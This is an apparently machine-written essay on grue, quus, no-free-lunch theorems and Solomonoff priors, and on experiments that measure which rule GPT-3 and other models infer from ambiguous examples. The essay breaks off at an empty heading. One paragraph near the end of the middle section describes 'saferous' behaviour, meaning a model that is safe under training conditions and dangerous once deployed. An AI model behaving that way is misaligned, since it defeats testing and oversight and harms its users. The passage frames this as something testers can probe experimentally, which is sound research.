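# What language model generalization experiments show about grue, quus and the underdetermination of rules by examples

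## Grue, quus and the claim that examples do not fix a rule

Any finite set of examples is consistent with more than one rule. The series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 fits the rules "add 2" and "add 2 up to 10, then add 3" equally well. This is called the underdetermination of rules by examples. Two rules are rivals if they agree on every example so far but disagree about some further case. A rule is gerrymandered if it fits the examples but changes at an arbitrary point, as the second rule does.

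The claim that examples do not fix a rule is best known today from two puzzles. In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to raise a difficulty about prediction. In 1982 Saul Kripke, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, used an invented arithmetical function, "quus", to raise a difficulty about meaning. Both wrote mainly about people, but the artificial neural networks behind today's language models are in a similar position, because they learn from finitely many examples and then have to answer in cases the examples did not cover. They generalize to those cases in particular, measurable ways, often as a person would. How much this bears on grue and quus depends on what problems the two puzzles pose.

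### Goodman's emeralds

Goodman started from David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past experience places no logical restriction on what happens next, and that people predict as they do because repeated experience forms habits. In his lecture *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman defended this answer as reasonable but imprecise, because only some regularities produce habits of expectation. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," he wrote. For example, every word his audience had heard so far came before the lecture's final sentence, but nobody concluded that every word in the lecture would.

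Goodman's immediate target was the theory of confirmation, which tries to define when evidence supports a general statement. In the version he took from Carl Hempel, roughly, each observed instance of a generalization supports it. One piece of copper that conducts electricity does support the claim that all copper does. But one man in a lecture room who is a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is one. The two inferences have the same form, so form cannot explain why only the first works. Goodman used grue to show that this problem is general and cannot be solved by excluding a few odd cases like the third sons.

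Fix some time t. A thing is grue if and only if one of two conditions holds:

- someone examines it before t, and it is green; or
- nobody examines it before t, and it is blue.

Suppose that t has now arrived and that a gemmologist has recorded 500 emeralds, all green. She examined them all before t, so they are also all grue. Beside each entry "this emerald is green" she can write "this emerald is grue", which is just as true and reports the same observation. If instances support generalizations, her 500 emeralds support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as they support "all emeralds are green". But the next emerald out of the ground will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

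The definition does not require a stone to change colour. An emerald that is green and in the notebook stays both green and grue. Philosophers sometimes use looser versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) defines grue things as green before t and blue thereafter. Kowalenko, in *The Putnam-Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, prefers "green before t, or blue otherwise", and notes that one critic regards this as a serious misunderstanding but that Goodman himself used it in later work. The choice makes little difference to underdetermination, but it matters to some of the proposed solutions, which rely on the fact that Goodman's grue depends on whether anyone has examined the object.

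Predicates like "grue" can be constructed to support any prediction. Goodman defined "emerose" to apply to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far is grue, so the gemmologist's notebook also supports the prediction that the next roses will be blue. There are infinitely many such predicates, and they can depend on place instead of time. Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support applying it to unobserved cases. The new riddle of induction is to explain what makes "green" projectible and "grue" not.

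### The symmetry between green and grue

Most people's first reaction is that "grue" is a trick word, because its definition mentions a date and the definition of "green" does not. Rudolf Carnap, whose theory of confirmation Goodman was criticizing, made a similar objection and proposed allowing only "purely qualitative" predicates in inductive reasoning.

Goodman's answer requires a second term, "bleen", which is "grue" with the colours swapped. A thing is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before t, or if it is green and nobody examines it before t.

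| When examined | In terms of green and blue | In terms of grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| Before t | green | grue |
| Before t | blue | bleen |
| Not before t | green | bleen |
| Not before t | blue | grue |

Read from left to right, the table defines grue and bleen using green, blue and a date, t. Read from right to left, it defines green and blue using grue, bleen and the same date. A thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. For a speaker who began with "grue" and "bleen", "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, whether a predicate counts as qualitative is therefore relative to a language, and no test of grammar or meaning can separate projectible predicates from the rest.

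Simplicity does not help us choose between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" if it depends only on how a hypothesis looks on paper. Kowalenko compares the two hypotheses to lines on a graph, with time on the horizontal axis and colour on the vertical axis. If the colour axis runs from green to blue, the green hypothesis is a flat line and the grue hypothesis has a step at time t. If the axis is labelled with grue and bleen instead, the grue hypothesis is the flat line and the green hypothesis has the step.

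Norton (2004) argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New* that the symmetry between grue and green is the only new thing in Goodman's riddle. Hume already knew that a pattern can continue in many ways, and in the 1870s William Stanley Jevons gave numerical examples of patterns that break down. Goodman added an argument that no account of induction could choose between the continuations, because any formal property that counts in favor of green has an exact counterpart in grue.

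Norton thinks the argument is self-defeating. Perfect symmetry requires translating everything else we know into grue-like terms as well. After a complete translation, there may be no factual difference between the two descriptions, just as adding a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere changes the numbers but not the motion of any planet. Ordinarily the translation is incomplete, so some facts distinguish green from grue, and a theory of induction can use them. On this view, the riddle defeats only theories that cannot use such facts, above all the rule that instances of any predicate support its generalization.

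This reply seems largely right, and it usefully shifts the problem from definitions to encodings. The symmetry is between definitions, but the features a learner uses to represent examples need not be symmetrical. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, imagine a woman whose sensor detects grueness directly, but they have to assume that the device combines colour with information about the time, which a green detector does not need. This difference may well explain why a given learner finds green the easier predicate, though it does not yet show that the learner is right to rely on it.

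### Kripke's quus

Kripke's example concerns someone who has never added a number as large as 57. The figure is arbitrary. Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so some such limit exists for everyone. Faced with 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that the answer should have been 5, because the function she has always meant by "+" is not addition but quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* reproduces Kripke's definition:

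- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic admits that the idea that she meant quus is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and the sceptic challenges us to name that fact.

The sceptic questions whether anything she has done or thought makes "+" her sign for addition rather than quus. He accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and he allows her perfect recall of her past actions and thoughts. Saying that she learned a general instruction and has followed it ever since does not answer him, because the instruction consists of further words or symbols. She has had only finitely much practice with those too, so he can reinterpret them.

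The argument does not depend on arithmetic. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of "tabair", which applies to any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair found there. Someone who has never met a table at the base of the tower has used "table" in a way that also fits "tabair". Goodman's symmetry also applies to arithmetic functions. Kowalenko changes quus so that it gives x − y for large numbers, pairs it with a "quinus" that does the reverse, and shows that plus and minus then look contrived to anyone who starts from quus and quinus.

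An adequate answer to the sceptic must identify the fact that constitutes her meaning plus, and show why that fact makes 125 the answer she ought to give, not merely the one she does give. Kripke's sceptic considers and rejects a long list of candidates, including her dispositions to answer, the simplicity of the addition hypothesis, and the images or feelings that accompany calculation. He concludes that "there can be no such thing as meaning anything by any word". Kripke himself called that conclusion intolerable and looked for a way to live with the argument. Forty years later, Verheggen judges that the issues are as unresolved as when Kripke introduced them.

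### Three questions

Grue and quus are built in the same way and are easy to confuse. Kripke used the word "grue" itself to distinguish Goodman's problem from the one he finds in Wittgenstein, in a passage that Ian Hacking discusses in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of "Grue"* (1993). Goodman's problem is about prediction. All the grass anyone has seen so far was grue, so why not expect future grass to be grue too? The problem Kripke finds in Wittgenstein concerns meaning. Who is to say that by "green" I did not mean grue all along, in which case I should now apply the word "green" to the sky? How learners in fact behave is a third question.

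The descriptive question is which rule a learner will adopt. Researchers can test this empirically by presenting a case on which the rival rules give different answers. No single case eliminates every rival: an answer of 125 to 68 + 57 eliminates quus with its limit at 57, but not a similar function with its limit at 1,000. The evidence can still accumulate, as it does for any other claim about behaviour.

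Goodman's question is what justifies the adopted rule. *Counterfactuals and Grue* describes the riddle as a challenge both to explain our inductive policies and to vindicate them, and we might manage to explain them without being able to vindicate them. Goodman himself resisted separating the two tasks sharply. He held that we justify rules of inference by adjusting them to the inferences we accept, and justify those inferences by adjusting them to the rules, with no further standard to appeal to. His solution therefore rests on entrenchment, a predicate's record of use in a community's past predictions.

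Others want a reason that does not depend on our habits. Thorn and Schurz show that Carnap's restriction to qualitative predicates does not work, because it forbids some sound inferences and permits some bad ones. It forbids using a random sample to estimate how many members of a group were born in France. But it permits a predicate made by joining exact descriptions of everything in the sample with "or" and then adding "or is blue". This predicate is qualitative and fits the whole sample, yet it would lead us to predict that the rest are blue.

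A more promising idea is to consider what an emerald would have been like if nobody had looked at it. A green emerald would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. Thorn and Schurz similarly argue that when sampling is random and does not alter the things sampled, projecting green-like properties is reliable and projecting grue-like ones is not. This asymmetry is real, but it relies on our existing belief that looking at an emerald does not change its colour, and a determined sceptic will ask where that belief came from.

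Kripke asks what makes it true that a learner is following one rule and not another. This is usually read as a question about what facts there are, not about what anyone can know. Hannah Ginsborg disagrees, and traces the problem to the speaker's inability to know that her present answer conforms to her past use. On either reading, a complete record of the learner's answers so far doesn't settle the question, because the sceptic accepts that record from the start.

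### Language models as learners

A neural network is a program made of many simple units in connected layers. The strength of each connection is a number called its weight. During training the program processes examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the resulting rule by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pretrain the large models now in general use on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months. A language model learns to predict text at this stage. Developers then tune the model on narrower data, or with rewards for good answers. The weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model, but it can still pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, the text a user gives it. This ability is called in-context learning.

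A prior is the credence a learner gives each rule before it sees the examples. Suppose a learner initially considers "all emeralds are green" a thousand times more likely than "all emeralds are grue", and updates by the rules of probability. After it sees 500 green emeralds, the ratio is still a thousand to one, because both rules fit those observations equally well. When examples can't distinguish two rules, the prior determines which one the learner favors. A network contains no explicit list of rules and their probabilities, so researchers have to infer something like a prior from its generalization preferences, meaning its measurable tendency to extend ambiguous examples by one rule rather than another.

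Language models must have such preferences, because they can handle sentences that were not in their training data, which requires going beyond their examples. Noam Chomsky complained in 1969 that W. V. Quine's account of language learning paid too little attention to induction, and therefore implied that a person's language could contain only the sentences that person had encountered. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) revisits the complaint and endorses the linguist Marco Baroni's observation that every language model implements some theory of induction.

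Networks are useful as evidence because experimenters can inspect and change their training examples, structure and answers. Nobody can list the sums a child has seen, or raise the same child twice with a different set. Kripke imagines a speaker who has never added a number as large as 57. An experimenter can build a network with exactly that history, test it on 68 + 57, examine its weights, then change the design or the examples and test it again. These methods are well suited to the descriptive question, but it is less clear how far they help with the other two.

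Some recent work instead uses the puzzle as an objection to language models. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) argues that no model based solely on finite past use can capture meaning, because such use is compatible with endlessly many quus-like interpretations. The premise is Kripke's and the conclusion may be true, but the argument needs something more to count against machines in particular. Kripke's original subject was a human being, whose past use was also finite. His sceptic allowed every other fact about her mind and still found nothing that fixed what she meant.

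Some developers publish a great deal about how they train their models, but the *International AI Safety Report* finds that little is generally public about the development of the most advanced ones. Researchers who need to know exactly which examples a network has seen usually have to train one themselves or use one of the few whose developers have released the training data.

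## What the mathematics of learning proves about underdetermination

A learner here is any fixed procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a label for every other case. In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published a proof that, averaged over every possible way of labelling the cases, all learners are equally accurate on cases they have not seen. With two labels, that accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Such results, called no free lunch theorems, are the closest thing in the mathematics of learning to Goodman's riddle.

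### A case small enough to check by hand

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal, and a slightly changed version of their example shows the whole proof. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose someone has tried five kinds and found them all tasty. Each of the other three could be tasty (T) or not (N), so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 completions fit everything she knows.

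The table shows how many of the three untried bowls each of three learners predicts correctly. One learner extrapolates and predicts TTT. Another predicts NNN, a grue-like rule because its predictions change exactly where the evidence ends. The third predicts TNT.

| True completion | Learner predicting TTT | Learner predicting NNN | Learner predicting TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
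| TNT | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| NTT | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| NNT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total out of 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Every learner must get the same total, because for any one untried bowl, four of the eight completions make it tasty and four do not. Any prediction about that bowl is therefore right in exactly four completions. Over the three bowls, that makes 12 correct predictions out of 24, however the learner chose its predictions.

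*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the same count for any number of cases n and possible labels k. After m cases have been seen, k^(n−m) labellings remain, and they divide equally among the k answers for any unseen case. Wolpert's theorem applies the same idea to partly random labels too.

### Where the 50% comes from

The result depends on counting all eight completions equally, which amounts to assuming that a fair coin flip determines whether each untried bowl is tasty. Under that assumption, the five tasty bowls carry no information about the other three. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who concluded that equal weighting defines a random universe in which learning is impossible. All learners therefore do equally badly there.

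The result changes if we weight the completions differently. Suppose TTT has a probability of one half and the other seven completions share the other half equally. The extrapolating learner then gets 71% of the untried bowls right on average, and the learner that predicts NNN gets 29%.

Wolpert knew this, and replied that we could just as easily choose weights that favour the other learner, so anyone who uses a particular learner has to show that the real weights suit it. He also averaged over possible weightings and again found that no learner did better overall. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the weights in this second average also need a justification, which Wolpert has not supplied. Their objection seems right to the extent that equal weighting is itself a prior, and a peculiar one, because it rules out learning from experience in advance.

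A weaker theorem holds without any averaging. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. If the truth is NNN, for example, the extrapolating learner gets every untried bowl wrong and its grue-like rival gets every one right. So no such learner is best in every situation, and each one must favour some completions over others for reasons that are not in the data. Computer scientists call this an inductive bias. The theorem shows that a learner needs one, but it does not answer Goodman's question of which one it should have.

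One natural idea is to take the weights from the data people encounter. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that nearly all the labellings in Wolpert's average have no pattern. At most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real datasets are very different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several image and tabular datasets far below their uncompressed size. This is strong evidence that the problems people have given to computers so far are not drawn uniformly from all possible labellings.

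Past problems do not determine what the next problem will be like. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting argument also applies to learning which bias to use. Each past problem is one example and the next problem is an unseen case, so every possible next problem is consistent with the record. A thousand simple problems, for example, fit both "problems are simple" and "problems are simple until now".

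### Simplicity as a prior

Most people would say that "all emeralds are green" deserves more weight because it is simpler. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov independently found a way to make this precise. Both used the idea of a universal machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. Once we have chosen such a machine, we can define two quantities for any string of symbols x:

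- The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes the machine print x.
- Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x if coin flips supply its program. A particular program of length L contributes 2^(−L) to this probability.

Hutter (2009) explains in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that short programs contribute most to M(x), so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). Each extra bit of complexity halves the prior.

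To apply this to emeralds, we can write G for each green one and B for each blue one, in the order people examine them. A very short program prints G forever. A program for the grue hypothesis must print G up to emerald t and B from then on, so it also has to specify t. If that takes 30 bits, the grue hypothesis starts out about a billion times less probable than the green one. The 500 green emeralds in the gemmologist's notebook leave this ratio unchanged, so the green hypothesis is still strongly favoured.

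The grue hypothesis always keeps some probability. Hutter notes that the probability Solomonoff's method gives to a surprise at position t cannot fall below about 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs t. Surprises therefore stay more probable at positions with short descriptions. A change of colour at the millionth emerald would ordinarily get more probability than one at emerald 734,581.

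If a computable probability distribution generates the data, the method's predictions converge on the true probabilities. However, no program can calculate M exactly. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) traces this difficulty to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can compute a sequence that it predicts badly, by always choosing a next symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Another computable predictor would get that sequence exactly right. The weaker no free lunch theorem therefore still applies to any learner that we could build.

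### A machine that prefers grue

Both definitions depend on the choice of machine. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

Because U is universal, some program makes it imitate V. Given that program followed by V's shortest program for x, U prints x. The imitation program has the same length whatever x is, and the argument also works with U and V exchanged, so the shortest programs for x on the two machines differ in length by at most a constant. The corresponding priors therefore differ by at most a constant factor. For this reason, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this field generally treat the choice of machine as unimportant.

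For Goodman's purposes it is not. Take an ordinary machine U and attach a converter to its output that swaps G and B from emerald t onwards. Call the result V. It is still universal, because to make V print any sequence we only need the program that makes U print the swapped version. But now:

- K_V(all green) = K_U(green, then blue from t)
- K_V(green, then blue from t) = K_U(all green)

The 30-bit advantage of green has become a 30-bit disadvantage, so the prior now favours grue by a billion to one. The invariance theorem still holds, because its constant only has to cover the bits needed to describe the converter, most of which specify t. But the gap between the two hypotheses is the same size, so a difference that counts as negligible under the theorem is enough to reverse their ranking.

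No sample collected before t can change the ratio between the two hypotheses on either machine. A single green emerald after t would refute this version of grue, but we could then build a converter with a later t. For any finite sample, some universal machine ranks a gerrymandered continuation above the ordinary one.

Sterkenburg reconciles this with a theorem that seems to make the choice of machine irrelevant. The theorem fixes two machines and then lets the sequence grow, so the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero. But if the sequence is fixed first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. Goodman's riddle is a case of this second kind, because we already have the emeralds and must choose a language to describe them in.

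Solomonoff's guarantee also holds for V. If emeralds stay green, a predictor based on V will make a bad mistake at t and then recover. Sterkenburg argues on similar grounds that the guarantee does not depend on simplicity, since it requires only that every computable hypothesis receive some positive weight. This seems to be the most damaging point against using Solomonoff's theory to justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, because the theory's main theorem holds equally for a prior that most people would consider absurd.

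### Can the constant be ignored?

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, approaches the problem through a theory of learnability that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In its simplest form, the learner considers a finite set H of possible rules, one of which is true. Its examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases it will face later. Then

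m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every rule in H that fits all of them is wrong on no more than a fraction ε of future cases. The reason is that a rule with a higher error rate has less than a (1 − ε)^m chance of surviving m examples, and there are at most |H| such rules. For a thousand rules, an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, about 230 examples suffice. A million rules require only about 370.

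This result shows when induction works, and Aaronson sees it as a partial justification of Occam's razor, since a small set of rules is one whose members all have short descriptions in some language. But it gives no reason to prefer green to grue, because the bound depends on the number of rules, and that number stays the same when every rule is translated from green-talk into grue-talk.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an arithmetical example of the same difficulty. Their functions act on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. Suppose we have seen 4 go to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious rule is f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0, but f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits equally well and sends 0 to 9. The first rule belongs to the set of straight lines, and the second to a set of cubics that all have the same two leading terms. Each set has 361 members. Nothing in the theorem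 favours the lines over the cubics, even though the set of cubics looks contrived.

The grue problem also violates the theorem's assumption that the observed cases and the cases to be predicted are drawn from the same distribution. The gemmologist's emeralds all come from before t, and the disputed cases all come from after it. If both were drawn from the same distribution, her sample would include emeralds from both sides of t and would soon refute one of the hypotheses. Aaronson regards this assumption as the theory's most serious drawback, because scientists often want to predict things unlike anything they have observed.

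Aaronson suggests that grue is a "small-n effect", though he does not claim to solve the riddle. A language with the wrong colour words might make descriptions ten times longer, but it would not change whether their length grows polynomially or exponentially with the size of the problem. That is correct, and it gives complexity theorists good reason not to worry about vocabulary. It helps less when the number of emeralds is fixed, and Aaronson concedes that the choice of words could matter for predicting their colour. He thinks that why grue goes "against the grain of the world" is a question about the world and not about our concepts.

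### Is there a privileged language?

If the constant cannot be ignored, perhaps some machines are more natural than others. Hutter lists grue among the classic problems that he had earlier argued Solomonoff's theory overcomes, though he expected that convincing people would take more argument. The same list includes the problem of identifying "natural" universal machines, which he calls the most important open problem in the theory and probably the hardest. The two look like the same problem, because until someone can say what makes a machine natural, the theory has no grounds for excluding the machine with the converter.

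*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a partial answer. If some classes of machines are better suited to induction, they cannot be classes that give arbitrary weights to universal machines. This rules out some classes but does not identify the suitable machines. The paper also cites a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any policy in any environment can count as optimal on some universal machine.

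Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, tries to use measurement to identify the privileged language. He begins with an extreme version of Goodman's trick. For any theory, however complicated, one can define a quantity Ξ that equals zero exactly when the theory is true. The theory then becomes one short law, Ξ = 0. This trick works against any measure of simplicity that depends only on how a theory is written.

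Scorzato answers that a theory must also list quantities that we can measure directly and use to define all its other measurements. A direct measurement must give a central value with an error bar that forms a single unbroken range. The complexity of a theory is then the length of its shortest equivalent formulation, where equivalent formulations are logically equivalent and predict the same measurements with the same precision. We can write any theory as Ξ = 0, but for most realistic theories we cannot measure Ξ directly.

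To see how this might apply to grue, suppose we examine a clearly green stone at about time t, but our clock is slightly unreliable and we cannot tell whether t has passed. We measure the stone's colour as a narrow range around green. On a scale from grue to bleen, the stone could have either of two separate values but nothing in between, so the measurement has no unbroken error bar.

This approach is more promising than counting symbols because it uses facts about instruments that Goodman's table of definitions omits, but it also depends on those facts. The grue sensor that Thorn and Schurz imagined would give unbroken error bars for grue and broken ones for green, if it could work without information about the time. We have good physical reasons to think it could not, but those reasons also come from past experience. Scorzato would probably accept this. He holds that a solution to the new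 riddle should give a general rule that describes how scientists choose theories, and that asking it to guarantee future success returns us to Hume's problem. His proposal may succeed by that standard, but it would not persuade someone who doubts that our instruments will keep working as they have.

### Starting from what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for an absolute notion of simplicity. They observe that any prior is a preference for short descriptions in some code, because we can always assign the shortest codewords to whatever the prior favours. They replace simplicity with accessibility, which is how long a program has to be if it can consult everything the learner already has. For example, someone with a copy of *Hamlet* can specify its whole text in a few words. Ebtekar and colleagues call the information the learner already has its vantage point,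 and define a version of Solomonoff's prior that has access to it.

Their main theorem concerns regret, the extra loss a predictor has compared with a rival. Apart from a constant, the regret of their universal predictor is no greater than the information about the data that the rival's program contains and the vantage point lacks. They also prove that no short program can be expected to create such information. A rival with next year's football results written into it could beat the universal predictor, but we have no way to build it today.

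This result limits the extra loss the universal predictor can suffer by favoring green over grue. Suppose the learner's existing information makes green easy to specify, and specifying t takes 30 bits. If emeralds do turn blue at t, the universal predictor's total loss will exceed that of a grue-based predictor by only about 30 bits plus a constant. The guarantee does not require the world to be simple, because it only limits how much better another predictor could have done.

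The theorem has limits, some of which Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. The universal predictor is not computable. The theorem applies to one way of scoring probabilities, and it fails if we count wrong predictions instead, because Putnam's construction can make the predictor wrong every time. A more basic limit is that the guarantee depends on the information the learner starts with. A learner whose stored information was all in terms of grue and bleen would have its own version of the theorem, with the 30 bits counting against green instead of grue. So the theorem may explain why it is reasonable for us to expect green emeralds, given the information we have, but it does not show that we started with the right information.

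The paper's larger claim, that a theory of generalization in modern AI needs universal induction, goes further than the theorem does. Sterkenburg points out that any computable learner counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method on some machine, so describing a network this way does not yet distinguish it from any other learner. He recommends studying each learner's particular bias and the kinds of data it suits. The two positions are closer than they look, since specifying a network's vantage point in detail would largely specify its bias.

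Sterkenburg and Grünwald also treat justification as relative to a starting point. They argue that many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses someone has chosen for the problem. We can prove that such a method does well relative to its model. That is enough to show that choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data is more sensible than choosing the one with the most, although Wolpert's equal weighting had seemed to imply otherwise. But *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) finds no absolute justification for any model, including a simple one. Someone could use the same proofs with a model that includes grue and leaves out green.

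### What an experiment could refute

No experiment could refute the claim that finite examples fit more than one rule, because the claim follows from counting. Examples covering five of eight bowls leave eight possible combinations of answers for the other three. There would still be eight even if a network extended every set of examples exactly as a person would in every test.

The learner's next answer need not be arbitrary or unpredictable, though people sometimes infer that it must be. The no free lunch theorems don't support that inference, because they assume that each learner is a fixed procedure, or at least one with fixed probabilities. The learner that predicted NNN is entirely predictable, and its average score is still 50%. That figure is an average over everything that might be true about the bowls, so it implies nothing about what a given learner will answer.

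Finding out whether real learners are arbitrary therefore requires experiments. An experimenter could train a thousand small networks, each from different random starting weights, on the five tasty bowls and record what each network predicts for the other three. If all eight completions were equally likely, each would turn up about 125 times, give or take ten or so. If one turned up 400 times, chance would not be a plausible explanation. The simplicity bias that researchers have measured in neural networks is this kind of departure from equal weighting.

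Ebtekar and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI safety. They call behaviour "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training and fails once the model is in use, every safe response in the training data was also saferous. Here too, logic cannot rule out that the model learned the saferous rule, but testers can find out by experiment if they can guess which condition to change and then observe what the model does.

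## How experiments find out which rule a model took from ambiguous examples

Suppose a prompt contains favourable reviews of films, each labelled 1, and unfavourable reviews of restaurants, each labelled 0. The labels might depend on sentiment or on topic. To find out which rule a language model has picked up, we can show it a favourable review of a restaurant. It will answer 1 if it is going by sentiment and 0 if it is going by topic. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used this idea to measure which rules models favour in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*.

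### Scoring the choice

The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose two rules, h₁ and h₂, that each give every text a label of 0 or 1.
2. Write a prompt of labelled examples on which h₁ and h₂ agree, with equal numbers of 0s and 1s.
3. Add a disambiguating item, which is a text that h₁ and h₂ label differently, and record the model's answer. Repeat this with many such items, making sure that h₁ gives a 1 to exactly half of them.
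4. Count how often the answers match each rule.

If there are N disambiguating items and f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item xᵢ, the score for a rule h is

accuracy(h) = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = h(xᵢ)],

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the answer matches the rule and 0 if it does not. "Accuracy" is a slightly misleading name, because neither rule is the correct one. Every answer matches exactly one of the two rules, so their accuracies add up to 1.

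An accuracy of 0.5 means that the model shows no overall preference between the two rules. Because the items are balanced, a model can score 0.5 by always answering 1, by guessing, or by using sentiment for short reviews and topic for long ones. Adding some items on which the two rules agree would help, since a model that had learned either rule would get those right and one that was guessing would not. Si and colleagues instead shuffled the examples and corrected for language models' tendency to repeat whichever label is most common or most recent in the prompt.

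The score also measures how often a model's predictions match a rule, not how strongly the model favors it, so an accuracy of 0.98 doesn't mean a prior of 98%. Si and colleagues counted whichever label the model gave the higher probability. A model that gave the sentiment label a probability of 51% on every item would score 1, and so would a model that gave it 99%.

### GPT-3 on reviews, comments and sentence pairs

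Si and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in January 2023. The base model had learned only to predict text, while the tuned model had also been trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight for each label, and no description of the task. Each figure below is the share of answers on 1,200 disambiguating items that matched the rule in the first column, averaged over three random sets of examples.

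| Rule | Rival rule | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Final punctuation mark | 98% | 99% |
| Sentiment of a review | Length | 98% | 99% |
| Sentiment of a review | Topic (film or restaurant) | 56% | 92% |
| Toxicity of a comment | Length | 37% | 46% |
| Toxicity of a comment | Words in capitals | 32% | 49% |
| Toxicity of a comment | Average over all rivals | 46% | 46% |
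| Whether one sentence implies another | Average over all rivals | 32% | 66% |
| Yes-or-no answer to a question | Average over all rivals | 38% | 73% |

Both models showed a clear bias toward sentiment over punctuation or length, but the base model's bias toward sentiment over topic was much weaker. With 1,200 items, chance alone would move a score by only a point or two, so the 56% is probably not due to the choice of test reviews. It could still be due to the choice of prompt examples, since there were only three sets.

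For toxic comments, Si and colleagues found no clear preference, which is fair for the average and for the rivals based on the gender, race or religion a comment mentions, where the base model's scores for toxicity were between 48% and 53%. But the base model did lean towards length and capital letters.

On the two tasks that involve pairs of texts, the base model tended to follow the rival rules, which Si and colleagues describe as shallow, but on the implication task this depended on the rival. There, the model followed genre (such as government document against fiction) about 88% of the time and word overlap about 70% of the time, but it had almost no preference between implication and length. These results may reflect ability as well as preference, because judging whether one sentence implies another is hard, and a model that can't do it can't follow the implication rule. The tuned model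 favoured the ordinary rule on both tasks, perhaps because its extra training had included similar tasks.

### How much evidence changes a preference

Si and colleagues then replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones that contradicted the sentiment rule and supported its rival. When the rival was topic, the tuned model's agreement with sentiment fell from 92% to less than 1%. When the rival was punctuation, agreement fell only from 99% to 98%. Telling the model to go by punctuation lowered it only to 85%.

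A learner that followed the rules of probability and considered only rules without exceptions would reject the sentiment rule after a single counterexample. The tuned model may have treated the labels as unreliable or had trouble detecting punctuation. Either way, it favored sentiment even when punctuation fit the examples better.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, compared models with an ideal learner. They wrote sentences that each had two features, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions an animal and an outdoor place. The ideal learner guesses until the examples show which feature determines the label, then makes no mistakes. Over 20 examples, every model did considerably worse than the ideal learner. However, fine-tuning ordinary language models on a few ambiguous prompts greatly improved their performance on new tasks,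 so training can change how well a model uses disambiguating evidence.

A few clear examples are sometimes enough for a model to find the intended rule. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), Google's small open model Gemma-2 2B was still 95% accurate when seven of its ten examples were ambiguous. When the researchers replaced the internal signals from the three clear examples with signals from prompts whose examples were all ambiguous, accuracy fell almost to zero. Replacing the signals from the seven ambiguous examples made little difference.

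### Later models and simpler rules

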